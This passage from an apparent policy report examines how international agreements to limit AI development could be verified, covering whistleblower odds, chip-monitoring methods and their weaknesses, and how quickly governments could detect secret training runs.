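**Whistleblowers** might reveal other secret projects. If each person on a project has a 0.2% chance of exposing it in any month, a project with 300 people has about a 45% chance of exposure each month, but one with 20 people has only about a 4% chance. Secret projects may need fewer people as AI does more of the research. These estimates are also too high for a state that punishes disclosure harshly. Even the huge Soviet biological weapons programme stayed largely secret for years.

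*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) combines several of these methods, describing six largely independent approaches for overseeing work on thousands of high-end chips. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, including whistleblowers. If each approach missed half of all breaches independently of the others, all six would together miss less than 2%. But a cheat who hid a whole site could defeat several approaches at once, so the real figure would be higher. Baker and colleagues also warn that some of the technology has not yet been built or thoroughly tested.

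| Method | Ready now? | What evades it |
|---|---|---|
| Factory counts | Yes, if producers cooperate | Older and smuggled chips, closed factories |
| Location checks | In part, with little experience at scale | Copied keys, chips kept offline |
| Satellites and power records | Yes, for large sites | Small sites, hidden uses of known sites |
| Records of training runs | No, still mostly research | Undeclared chips |
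| Inspectors on site | Yes, if states allow them in | Undeclared sites |
| Whistleblowers | Yes, but unreliable | Small teams, fear of punishment |

Amodei wants a limit on self-improving AI, which would be harder to verify than a limit on training because an AI system that writes code for its successor uses chips in much the same way as one that writes code for a customer. Inspectors would have to look at the work itself, as embedded evaluators do, and China has so far been unwilling to give outsiders that access.

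### Detection time and the size of the lead

Governments have to detect a breach early enough to respond before the cheat gains from it. Suppose they take four months to discover a secret site with 10,000 chips and two more to agree on a response. Today they would interrupt a training run there when it was about 63% complete. After an eightfold gain in efficiency, the same run would have finished almost five months before they acted.

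The time available to detect cheating also depends on how much the agreement slows everyone else. Finke estimated that America leads China by seven months. If American developers stopped completely while China secretly continued at full speed, China would catch up in seven months. If the agreement only halved the American developers' speed, catching up would take fourteen months. Detection can therefore be slower under a mild slowdown than under a full stop, for the same reason that Downs and colleagues thought deeper treaties need stronger enforcement. These figures are the worst case, because a secret project would probably have fewer chips and people than an open one.

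Satellites might find a new data centre while it is being built, but construction can take as little as four months. A forbidden run at a declared site with 100,000 chips would take only 29 days, so yearly inspections would almost certainly come too late. Catching it would require devices or inspectors that stay in the building. States could therefore begin to check an agreement to slow down large, visible sites now, using satellites and resident inspectors. A strict limit that also covered small sites would need tools that do not exist yet, and those sites become more dangerous each year as algorithms improve.
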